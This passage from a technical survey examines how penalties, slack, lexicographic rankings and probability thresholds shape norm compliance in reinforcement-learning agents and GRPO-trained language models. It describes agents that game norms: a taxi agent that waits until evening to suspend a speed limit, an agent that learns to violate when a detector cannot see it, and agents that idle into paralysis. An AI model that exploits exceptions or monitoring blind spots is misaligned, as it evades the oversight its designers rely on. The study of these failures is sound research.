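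Slack can also add up over a run. The agent compares its options again in every state, so a slack of one violation may permit another violation at each step.

### Slack on the task to avoid side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, had already used slack with the task ranked first. They studied harms that a designer had left out of the agent's model, such as a rug that gets dirty because a robot takes the quickest route and pushes a box over it. They put the task first because they considered only harms that are undesirable but not dangerous. If the detour took ten times as long, the owner might prefer a dirty rug. Ranking also avoids converting the robot's time and the cost of cleaning into a common unit.

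In their method, the slack δ is the most task return the agent may give up over the whole run. To stay within it, the agent may lose at most (1 − γ)δ at each step, because

(1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ.

At γ = 0.95, a total slack of 10 allows a loss of 0.5 per step. This per-step cap keeps the slack from adding up without limit.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The program solves the task once with every action available and once without the actions that cause side effects, then subtracts the second return from the first. In the two-route example, with γ = 0.9 and entry into f as the side effect, the slack is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. If the task has no solution without those actions, the program reports an infinite slack, and the user has to decide how much loss to accept.

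The per-step rule keeps the total loss within the total slack, but it can exclude policies that the total slack would allow. With a total slack of 1.71, the rule allows a loss of only 0.171 at any one step, so it excludes the clean route, which loses the whole 1.71 at the first decision. The agent would need a total slack of 17.1 to take that route.

An agent with slack will also give up all the task return it is allowed to lose if doing so reduces side effects even slightly. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example in which raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the best possible return improves the side-effect score by only three units. A penalty handles this better because it sets how much task return the agent will give up to avoid each unit of harm.

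The robot still has to learn which actions cause harm. In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, it learned from the fewest examples when a person watched and corrected it. Asking 500 questions about randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects considerably. Demonstrations were less reliable, because they taught the robot nothing about places the demonstrator had not visited.

### When the size of the punishment does not matter

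Neufeld's 2022 Pac-Man paper claims that its method works regardless of the size of the punishment. To prove this, suppose that each violation is punished by p points instead of 1, and that the agent keeps a separate estimate of violations. Every policy's total punishment is then multiplied by p. Since p is positive, this does not change which policy has the smallest total, so an agent that compares violations first behaves the same at p = 1 and p = 1,000.

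This holds only if every violation has the same punishment. Doubling the punishment for one norm but not another could change which violations the agent chooses when it cannot avoid them all.

The agent must also compare violations before it considers reward. Neufeld tested a second method that adds its estimates of violations and reward, with a weight w on violations. That agent responds to w × p, so changing the weight has the same effect as changing the penalty. Neufeld cites a proof that a suitable weight exists, but the designer still has to find it and adjust it whenever p changes.

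Neufeld used a punishment of 1 in every experiment, so only the proof supports the claim that its size does not matter. In the small maze, the ranked and weighted agents learned the same policy. As described earlier, they ate five sixths fewer ghosts than an ordinary agent, and they won 82% of their games compared with its 68.5%. When a supervising program also blocked forbidden moves, the agents ate one ghost in 1,000 games and scored about 14 points more on average. Most of the remaining violations were therefore avoidable, and even after 9,000 training games the ranked agent had not fully learned the best policy under its ranking.

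### Bringing about an exception to a norm

Ranking norm compliance above the task does not help if an agent can suspend the norm. In one version of Alcaraz's taxi grid, waiting for a passenger carried no penalty, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and could exceed the speed limit. The agent waited until evening to collect its passenger, then drove fast. It earned the highest possible reward, 140.5, with no violations. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside.

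This is the norm avoidance mentioned earlier. In Alcaraz's view, an agent may disregard a suspended norm in two situations. In the first, something outside the agent's control suspended the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying. In the second, the agent itself suspended the norm while pursuing a different legitimate goal, which it could not have reached compliantly without suspending the norm. His formal definition requires both conditions, but his test cases accept either.

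The program records exceptions, and it also records whether the agent does what the norm prohibits, even while the norm is suspended. Alcaraz calls this non-compliance, which counts as a violation only when no exception applies. The agent is responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have.

The program passes back the minimum value along a route rather than the sum because of this test for responsibility. Suppose an obstacle has already suspended a norm, which gives a signal of −1 on every step, and the agent can finish in three steps or eight. The minimum is −1 on both routes, but the sums are −3 and −8, which would make an agent that took the longer route appear responsible for an exception it did not cause.

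Alcaraz compares an agent that only maximises reward with three rankings:

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions the agent is responsible for, and then maximises task reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before task reward. It reaches as many goals as possible, then minimises all non-compliance, whoever caused the exception.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses non-compliance if the agent triggered the exception on its best lawful route to some goal.

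The six test cases vary who suspends the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether the agent has a second goal:

| Case | Situation | Correct behaviour | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An obstacle blocks the road, which permits driving on the pavement. There is no detour | Drive on the pavement | All four agents |
| 2 | The same obstacle, with a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
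| 3 | An energy system may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than the optimal amount from a shared pool | Take the optimal amount and do not buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 4 | The system takes less because it shares energy with its neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5 | A tram may speed when it is late, so it could wait for more passengers and then speed | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
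| 6 | The tram has a second goal, serving extra passengers at a busy stop | Wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-maximising agent solves one case, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. Lex fails Case 2 because the agent did not cause the obstacle, so driving on the pavement counts against it only in the general measure of non-compliance, which Lex does not use. Lex-C uses this measure but ranks it below reaching the goal. If it ranked compliance above the goal, the car in Case 1 would stay where it is, because that is the most compliant option.

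In Case 4, Lex and Lex-C share the energy but do not buy any, because the system itself caused the exception. Lex-O excuses the purchase because sharing was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz concedes that people may disagree about this case, and recommends Lex-C to those who do.

These environments are tiny, have no randomness, and were designed to represent the categories in his definition. They show that the rankings work as intended, but not how well an agent would learn them in a larger task. The designer also has to label the exceptions and, for Lex-C and Lex-O, the goals. Lex-O checks where a route leads, not why the agent took it, so each labelled goal may give the agent another opportunity to suspend a norm.

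### An obligation on the probability of a violation

A designer can also directly specify the minimum probability that the agent stays out of a forbidden state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do this for the drone that carries biohazardous material past a playground. They write the obligation as a logical formula that requires the drone to have at least a 0.75 probability of never entering the playground. They leave the task reward unchanged.

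The obligation has to allow some risk, because even the safest policy avoids the playground with a probability of only 0.998. In the wind, each of the drone's moves succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas advise basing the threshold on a risk analysis and on how much risk the people affected will accept.

This requirement doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards or on γ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policies are acceptable, and a violation 100 steps away counts as much as an immediate one. But, like a budget, the requirement lets the agent commit violations up to the permitted limit. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, a threshold of 0.75 would let the agent enter f on a quarter of its runs, raising its average return from 7.29 to 7.72.

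Shea-Blymyer and Abbas find a policy for the drone by starting from the one with the highest reward and gradually changing how often it takes each action. They calculate which changes would most increase the probability of avoiding the playground, and which would most increase the return. One method applies the average of the two sets of changes. Another increases the probability until it reaches the threshold, then increases the return, and switches back whenever the probability drops too low.

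| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | Near 0 | 142 |
| Average of the two directions | Near 1 | Slightly below 110 |
| Alternating between them | Around 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The drone therefore gains only about 10 points by accepting a 25% risk of flying over the playground. With the alternating method, the probability of avoiding the playground keeps moving slightly above and below 0.75, so a designer should check the final policy before using it.

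Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested agents that had to discover the rewards for themselves in 24 random grids. In some tests, they trained the agent only to increase its reward, while a program called a shield blocked any move that would break the obligation. The agent committed no violations during training but did not learn a safe policy, since without the shield its policy would have satisfied the obligation with an average probability below 0.2.

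Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, work in the other direction. They start with a policy that satisfies the obligation and improve its return one state at a time. In each state, the program considers only actions that keep the probability of success from that state above the threshold, and it changes the action only if this raises the return. The final policy is guaranteed to be a local optimum, so no single permitted change would improve it, though several changes at once might.

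Checking each state separately does not always ensure that the agent meets its obligation as a whole. Suppose an agent must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.5. From the start, it reaches a junction half the time and fails otherwise. At the junction, one action always leads to the target, and another earns more reward but leads there only half the time. The second action meets the threshold at the junction, but an agent that plans to take it has only a 0.25 probability of reaching the target from the start. To rule this out, the program would have to recalculate the probability from the start after each change. Makarova and Abbas do check the final policy in their experiments.

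The algorithm was tested on a robot with only six possible states. The robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 0.85. The basic algorithm stopped at a policy that satisfied this obligation but did not have the highest return. With random changes added to help it escape that policy, the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### When every useful action carries some risk

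The main objection to ranking norms first is that the agent may do nothing, like the car that stays in its garage. This is a problem when doing nothing is the safest option, but not when every option breaks a norm, because the agent then takes the least bad one.

This happened to Neufeld's agent in the larger Pac-Man maze, where the program estimated values with a formula instead of a table. The ranked agent stayed in its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate about one ghost in every 30. Inexact estimates may have made the ranked agent even more cautious by lowering the estimated value of harmless moves.

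One reply is to treat all risks below a threshold as equally acceptable and choose between them based on the task. Neufeld's method already has such a threshold but sets it at 0, which makes the ranking strict. Alcaraz considers the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary, though an expert also has to set the slack in his own method.

A slack allows more risk when the lowest possible risk rises, while a threshold stays fixed. Suppose the drone's lowest possible risk is 0.002 in ordinary wind and 0.3 in a storm. A slack of 0.05 would allow a risk of up to 0.052 in ordinary wind and 0.35 in the storm. A threshold of 0.05 would allow a risk of up to 0.05 in both, so no flight would qualify in the storm. The agent would then take the least risky action, which may be to stay on the ground.

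Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a probability threshold can also look arbitrary, since one could ask why it is 0.5 and not 0.51. They reply that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of a system's parts and from a wider safety case. This makes a probability easier to justify than a number of reward points, but the designer can still set the threshold too high. If the drone had to avoid the playground with a probability of 0.999, no policy would meet the threshold. The alternating method would then raise the probability as far as it could and ignore the return, like an agent that ranks the norms first.

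A designer could also make the task a norm and rank it above the norm that causes the paralysis, as with the merchant's deadline. The drone would then have to fly, but it would accept any risk to the playground for a slightly better chance of delivery. Penalties that imitate a ranking avoid both extremes only if the designer makes them small enough that the task still affects what the drone does.

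Where people control the agent's environment, they can sometimes remove the conflict instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that a person make small changes to the environment, such as moving the rug. This can eliminate side effects that no policy could have avoided in the original environment, and the agent does not need information about them.

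## How reward normalisation alters a penalty, in deep learning and language models

The thresholds in earlier sections assume that the agent learns from the penalty exactly as the designer wrote it. Many deep-learning programs rescale rewards first, because very large or very small rewards make training unstable. Clipping, the crudest method, makes a penalty of 100 identical to a penalty of 1. A method widely used for language models scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Depending on what the other answers earned, this method can turn a penalty of 0.001 into a strong deterrent, or make a violation more likely despite a penalty of 0.5.

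### Clipping

In many algorithms the size of each update is proportional to the return, as *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, so settings that suit one task fail on another. Researchers first tested DQN on Atari games, where scores differ greatly from game to game, so it clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the agent can then no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

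An agent with clipped rewards also cannot distinguish large penalties from small ones. In the earlier conflict between norm A, with a penalty of 3, and norm B, with a penalty of 8, it would lose 1 whichever norm it broke.

Clipping can also erase a penalty. Eating a frightened ghost in Pac-Man earns 200 points. If the designer subtracts 168, the minimum penalty estimated earlier for the larger maze, the step still earns 32. Clipping reduces this to 1, the same reward the agent would receive without the penalty. Only a penalty above 200 would make the clipped reward negative.

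In the two-route example, clipping has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.9, the penalty on f must exceed 1.71 to make the agent avoid f, so a penalty of 1 is too small without clipping. Clipping reduces the goal's reward from 10 to 1 but leaves the penalty at 1. The forbidden route then returns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the clean route returns 0.73, so the agent avoids f.

### Running normalisation

Other programs track the size of past rewards or returns and rescale them as training proceeds. The best-known method is Pop-Art, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). It shifts and scales the network's training targets to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions unchanged in the original units. On Atari games without clipping, Pop-Art kept the typical size of an update between about 1 and 20 in 95% of games. Without Pop-Art or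 clipping, the range covered more than six orders of magnitude.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art on Catch, a simple game. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 cut a standard algorithm's score from 0.99 to 0.002, but with Pop-Art the algorithm scored 0.996. Neither version learned with rewards divided by 1,000.

Pop-Art rescales penalties and task rewards together, so the same policy remains optimal and the penalty on f must still exceed 1.71. This no longer holds if a program normalises only the task reward and subtracts the penalty afterwards. Suppose it divides the task reward by its running standard deviation, then subtracts 2 for entering f. Early in training, the agent reaches the goal on one step in 1,000. The standard deviation is 0.32, so the goal reward becomes 31.6 and the penalty would have to exceed 5.41. Once the agent has learned the forbidden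 route, it reaches the goal on every second step. The standard deviation is then 5, so the goal reward becomes 2 and any penalty above 0.34 is enough.

Some programs also subtract the running mean from every reward. This amounts to subtracting a constant at every step, which favours shorter routes in tasks that end.

### Scoring answers against each other

When a designer trains a language model with reinforcement learning, the prompt is the start state, the model's answer is the run, and a checking program usually gives the reward at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples several answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

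advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The comparison replaces a second network that would estimate the expected reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training such a network for language models as computationally demanding.

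Subtracting a constant from every reward in a group has no effect, because it lowers the mean by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also has no effect, because the standard deviation scales in proportion. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested both changes on stored answers and found that the updates stayed almost identical. If every answer in the group contains the violation, the penalty is the same for all of them, so it cancels and the model learns nothing from it.

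Now suppose that four answers all succeed, but one of them breaks a norm and loses p. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1 − p, with a mean of 1 − p/4. The clean answers lie p/4 above the mean and the violating one 3p/4 below it. The standard deviation is 0.433p, so p cancels:

- each clean answer has an advantage of 0.25p / 0.433p = 0.58
- the violating answer has an advantage of −0.75p / 0.433p = −1.73

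These numbers are the same at p = 0.001 and p = 1,000. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation differently and get 0.5 and −1.5.) When the answers score equally on the task, a tiny penalty therefore deters as strongly as a huge one. This solves a problem from earlier sections, where a learning agent could miss a small penalty between two equally good routes. The effect weakens for very small penalties, because most programs add a small number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.0001, a penalty of 0.01 still gives −1.69, but a penalty of 0.00001 gives only −0.07.

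Researchers have encountered this effect with rewards for style. *APR* (2026), which penalises needlessly long reasoning, notes that normalisation cancels the size of the penalty when all answers in a group are correct. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) adjusted rewards of 1 and −1 by at most 0.05 to favour some lines of reasoning over others that reached the same answer. They point out that the adjustment's coefficient approximately cancels when all answers agree. Training on 30 mathematics problems with one version of the adjustment gave an average accuracy 2.08 percentage points higher than training without it.

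The same amplification applies to trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained a recommender using the share of people who had named an item as the reward. When only one list of suggestions contained an item that anyone had named, that list received the same advantage whether one person out of 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a length control, went well, so the paper treats the failure as a worst case.

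*REI* (2026) limits the effect of a penalty by scaling the penalty to the spread of rewards in the group. But a penalty strictly proportional to that spread would be zero when all the answers have the same reward, which is when a small penalty would otherwise work best.

### When a very large penalty hides everything else

For a perfect optimiser, a penalty far above the threshold does no harm as long as a clean policy exists, but under GRPO it can. Suppose a group contains a clean success, two failures and a success with a violation that carries a penalty of 100. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −99, and the advantages are 0.59, 0.57, 0.57 and −1.73. The update encourages the failures almost as strongly as the clean success, because the penalty inflates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the rewards' differences from the mean. A minor violation in the same group, with a penalty of 0.1,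 would also have a positive advantage.

There is some sign of this outside language models. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tested five penalty strengths between 100 and 1,000 and found that compliance did not rise steadily with the penalty. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

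### When some answers fail

When the group includes failures, the size of a moderate penalty matters again. Suppose a group contains a clean success, a violating success and two failures, with rewards of 1, 1 − p, 0 and 0. The mean reward is (2 − p)/4. The violating success exceeds it by (2 − 3p)/4, so its advantage is positive when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.5, the advantages are 1.51 for the clean success, 0.30 for the violating success and −0.90 for each failure. The update therefore makes the violation more likely, though it reinforces the clean success more strongly.

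In general, if a fraction w of the answers fail and a fraction v succeed with a violation, the update discourages the violation only when

p > w / (1 − v).

For a group of eight answers with one violating success, this gives:

| Failures | Clean successes | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 7 | 0 |

As failures become rarer, the penalty needed to discourage the violation falls towards zero. With a penalty of 0.2, training would therefore encourage the violation while the model still fails often, and discourage it once the model has mastered the task. By then, the model may rarely produce answers without the violation. If only 1% of its answers avoid it, fewer than 8% of groups of eight will contain one, and the penalty cancels out in most of the other groups.

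If seven of eight answers fail and the only success commits a violation, any penalty p below 1 has no effect on the update. The rewards are 1 − p and seven zeros, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 − p. The violating answer has an advantage of 2.65 whether p is 0 or 0.9. This is a problem on hard tasks where the model finds the forbidden solution first.

The formula never gives more than 1, so if successes earn 1 and failures 0, a penalty of 1 is always enough to keep an update from encouraging a violation. A success with a violation then earns 0, the same as a failure without one, and the rewards are not spread as widely as they are with a penalty of 100.

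Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, blame the negative advantage. In their example, three of six answers are correct, and a length penalty lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer then has an advantage of −0.17 instead of 1, so training discourages it. Their method compares correct answers only with each other and never gives them a negative signal. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 77% less on simple mathematics problems and lost 1.1% in performance, while the nearest rival wrote 68% less and lost 4.3%. Excess length is tolerable in a correct answer, but if the penalty were for breaking a norm that the model should never break, this design would still encourage correct answers that broke it.

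### Removing the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues objected to the division for a different reason. Rewards have a small standard deviation on prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, so GRPO gives those prompts extra weight. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, the weight is about 2.3 times as large as at 50%. Their version, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation or by the length of each answer.

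Another option is to use the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, gives the formula. The table applies all three methods to the group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 1 − p. The last row assumes a large batch in which half of all answers succeed.

| Method | Clean answer, p = 0.01 | Violating answer, p = 0.01 | Clean answer, p = 1 | Violating answer, p = 1 |
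|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.0025 | −0.0075 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Batch mean and standard deviation | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

With Dr. GRPO, the size of the penalty matters again, so a small penalty has only a small effect. Dr. GRPO does not change the sign of any advantage, so the thresholds for groups with failures stay the same. With the batch mean as the baseline, a violating answer to an easy prompt has a positive advantage unless p exceeds 0.5, even if every other answer to that prompt was clean.

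It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. In the experiments of Liu, Chen and colleagues, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers much shorter and kept accuracy about the same. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found Dr. GRPO ahead of GRPO in accuracy by 0.003 and 0.018 in two runs, which is about the difference between two runs of the same method. Mistral's report on its own model, *Magistral* (2025), compared normalising over the group, over a small batch and not at all, and found no significant difference in performance. These comparisons concern task rewards, but the arithmetic predicts the biggest difference when a small penalty is added to a larger task reward.

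### Normalising each reward separately

The closest evidence on that comes from tasks with several rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call external tools, with up to 3 points for a correct call (or down to −3 for a wrong one) and 1 point for the required format. GRPO adds the two rewards and then normalises the sum. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then normalises again over the batch. The averages over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters were:

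| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A designer who removes the division so that penalties keep their intended size may therefore lose the effect of a small reward altogether. On a model twice the size, GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller, with gains of 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

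When rewards are normalised separately, the size of a penalty no longer matters, only its weight. Suppose the program records violations as a separate reward with a weight of u. In the group with one clean success, one violating success and two failures, each success has a task advantage of 1. The violating success also loses 1.73u, so the update discourages it once u exceeds 0.58. Each failure has a task advantage of −1 and gains 0.58u for being clean. If u exceeds 1.73, the weight is too high and the update encourages the failures because they are clean.

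Even the weight may have less effect than a designer expects. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a larger model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer, so the model learned to earn it first. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On problems from the AIME competition, accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

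### Adding constraints to GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine GRPO with Lagrange multipliers, which raise a penalty while violations exceed a budget. If the program adds reward and penalty before normalising, the penalty's effective weight is

λ × (standard deviation of the violations) / (standard deviation of the combined reward).

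When all answers get the same task reward, the combined reward varies only because of the penalty, so its standard deviation is λ times that of the violations. Dividing by this standard deviation cancels λ, so the penalty's effective weight is 1 however small λ is.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid where a fifth of the squares were lava, with a budget of 1% for touching lava and another 1% for letting the battery run low. When the program combined the signals before normalising them, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When it normalised each signal before combining them, violations rose towards the budget. A designer who wants no violations might prefer the first result, but it was a side effect of the normalisation, and the effective weights were noisy enough to reverse the relative importance of the goal and the lava.

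In simulated driving, the same distortion made compliance worse. A model with 3 billion parameters planned routes under three constraints, each with a target of 99% compliance. The results on recorded scenes include two of the constraints:

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, zero reward for any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 |
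| GRPO, fixed equal weights | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| PPO with Lagrange multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 |

Cancelling the whole reward at any violation did badly here, although it looks like a good choice from the arithmetic for groups with failures. Girgis and colleagues explain that the model then gets no signal about which constraint it broke or how well it did otherwise. None of the methods met the drivable-area target. PPO, which estimates values with a second network and so does not depend on groups, had fewer collisions and a higher score on a harder set of artificial scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

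On school mathematics problems, they treated correctness as a constraint and brevity as the task. Normalising each separately first raised correctness from 73.1% to 88.7% in the largest model, close to PPO's 89.1%. They acknowledge that this does not preserve the original objective exactly. The discrepancy matters less with a budget than with a fixed penalty, because the multiplier adjusts to compensate.

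### When the detector misses violations

A program can penalise only the violations it detects. If a detector catches a random fraction q of the visits to f, the expected penalty per visit is qp. In the two-route example at γ = 0.9, qp has to exceed 1.71, so p must exceed 3.42 if the detector catches half the visits and 17.1 if it catches a tenth. On each visit the detector misses, the agent collects 9 instead of the clean route's 7.29, and it learns from that reward too. If the detector also raises false alarms on a fraction a of clean runs, the difference in expected penalty between the two routes falls to (q − a)p.

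Raising the penalty to make up for missed visits doesn't work if the program clips rewards. The clipped penalty is at most 1 and the clipped forbidden route gains 0.171, so a detector that catches a tenth of the visits is too weak at any p. Under GRPO, a violation that the detector misses gets the same advantage as a clean success. If two of four successful answers break the norm and the detector catches one, the update encourages the missed violation with an advantage of 0.58. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that, in language models generally, GRPO amplifies whatever the checking program accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

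Detectors rarely miss at random. Suppose a detector catches 90% of visits to f by day and none at night. The expected penalty at night is then zero whatever the value of p, so an agent that can choose when to enter f would learn to do so at night.

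## Why no one penalty or discount factor works in every environment

For any penalty and discount factor fixed in advance, there is an environment in which the agent gets a higher return by entering a forbidden state. In some environments no penalty works, because one large enough to deter a reckless policy also makes the agent give up the task. Some norms can be expressed as a reward function only if the agent's state includes a memory. Guarantees are possible, but they either depend on assumptions about the environment, such as a known range of rewards, or don't ensure that the agent avoids forbidden states.

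### Moving the forbidden state

The two-route example and its mirror differ only in whether f lies on the short route or the long one, so an agent whose reward and discount factor do not depend on where f is will behave identically in both. It will enter f in the original if it takes the short route and in the mirror if it takes the long one. This limitation applies to constants, step costs and changes to γ, alone or combined.

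The original and the mirror need opposite changes to the step cost. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of more than 10/9 per step makes the agent take the clean route in the original but sends it through f in the mirror. A penalty on f avoids this conflict because it applies wherever f is. With a penalty of 2, the agent takes the clean route in both versions at any step cost below about 0.19 or any per-step bonus below about 2.41.

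### Rewards that outweigh a fixed penalty

A penalty on f can still be too small. Suppose a designer fixes the penalty p and the discount factor γ for every environment the agent will meet. In one of them, the agent takes a single step, which earns 0 if it is lawful and p + 1, before the penalty, if it enters a forbidden state. Entering still earns 1 after the penalty, so the agent enters. γ makes no difference because nothing is delayed.

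The same thing happens wherever a violation increases the task return. If violating adds g to the task return and n discounted visits to forbidden states, each penalized by p, then multiplying all task rewards by more than pn/g makes the violation worthwhile. As noted earlier, this does not happen in a tie, where g = 0.

### Rescaling and shifting the task

Cutting future reward at f holds up under rescaling, but it has a different weakness. Suppose that two routes each take three steps and γ = 1. The forbidden route enters f on the first step and ends with a reward of 12, while the clean route ends with 10. Either a penalty of 3 or a cut that halves all reward after f is enough to deter the agent. The table gives the returns when the designer changes the task rewards but not the deterrent:

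| Task rewards | Clean route | Forbidden route, penalty of 3 | Forbidden route, cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 100 | 117 | 60 |
| 5 less on every step | −5 | −6 | −4 |

Multiplying the rewards makes the penalty fail, but the cut still works. Subtracting 5 from the reward at every step makes the cut fail, because it then halves losses as well as gains. The penalty still works after the subtraction, but only because the two routes are equally long. If their lengths differed, the subtraction would lower the longer route's total reward more.

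Potential-based shaping can also stop a cut from working. Skalse and colleagues count it, along with multiplying rewards by a positive number, among the basic transformations they use to describe when two rewards are equivalent. Suppose a designer gives f a potential of 10 and every other state 0. Entering f adds 10 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 10, but the cut halves the subtraction. The forbidden route's return rises from 6 to 11, so the agent takes it. With the penalty, both terms count in full and cancel.

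### Late and unlikely violations

A penalty can cope with both rescaling and shifting, at least on routes of equal length, if the designer sets it to a fixed multiple of the gap between the highest and lowest task reward. Suppose this multiple is 10 and rewards run from 0 to 1, so the penalty is 10. An action earns 1 immediately and leads, with probability q, to a forbidden state k steps later. The alternative earns nothing and is clean. The agent chooses the clean action only if

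10 × q × γᵏ > 1.

Consider an action that earns a reward of 1 but risks a violation with a penalty of 10. At γ = 0.9, the penalty no longer deters the agent if the violation is certain but 22 or more steps away, or if it is immediate but has a probability below 10%. Delay and probability multiply, so a 20% chance of a violation ten steps later has an expected discounted penalty of only 0.70, and the agent accepts it. A larger penalty moves these limits but does not remove them. Raising γ to 1 would remove the effect of delay but not of probability.

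Giving less weight to an unlikely violation is reasonable when people would trade the norm off against other things. But if the norm is strict, the agent commits violations it could have avoided, because a clean action was available here.

### When every penalty is too small or too large

When every useful policy carries some risk, a larger penalty does not always solve the problem, although it would have in each environment so far. Suppose a careful policy earns 10 with a 1% chance of a violation, a reckless one earns 11 with a 1.05% chance, and doing nothing earns 0 with no risk.

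| Penalty | Careful | Reckless | Nothing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 5.75 | 0 | Reckless |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Reckless |
| 1,100 | −1 | −0.55 | 0 | Nothing |
| 2,500 | −15 | −15.25 | 0 | Nothing |

The careful policy is better than the reckless one only if the penalty p exceeds 1/0.0005, or 2,000, and better than doing nothing only if p is below 10/0.01, or 1,000. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the agent is reckless up to a penalty of about 1,048 and idle above that. If each policy consists of a single step, changing γ does not help either.

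This is a limit of scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one weighted sum. On a graph of return against risk, each policy is a point, and the penalty sets the slope of a set of parallel lines. The agent chooses the policy on the highest of these lines that reaches one. The line from doing nothing to the reckless policy passes through a return of 10.48 at a risk of 1%. The careful policy earns only 10 at that risk, so it lies below the line and no penalty makes the agent choose it. If it earned 10.6 instead, the agent would choose it under any penalty between 800 and 1,060.

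A designer can also reach points on the line by mixing the reckless and idle policies. An agent that is reckless on 95.2% of its runs and idle on the rest has an average risk of 1% and an average return of 10.48. If only averages matter, this mix is better than the careful policy. But anyone affected by a reckless run faces a 1.05% risk, and an idle run may leave someone without a delivery. So missing the careful policy matters to a designer who cares about what happens on each run, or who needs an agent that always behaves the same way.

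*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the same argument about deep learning in general. Its main example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x within a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. Minimising cos x + c sin x never gives this answer. If c is below 1, the result is π/2, which exceeds the limit. If c is above 1, the result is 0, where cos x is as large as it can be.

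An adaptive multiplier found the right answer at every limit tested, provided it was damped strongly enough. That method adjusts x gradually, so it may not help an agent that has to choose between three separate policies. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for soft preferences but object to them for strict requirements, partly on grounds of accountability, since a designer can relax a requirement by lowering a penalty without stating a new limit.

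### Requirements that no weighting can meet

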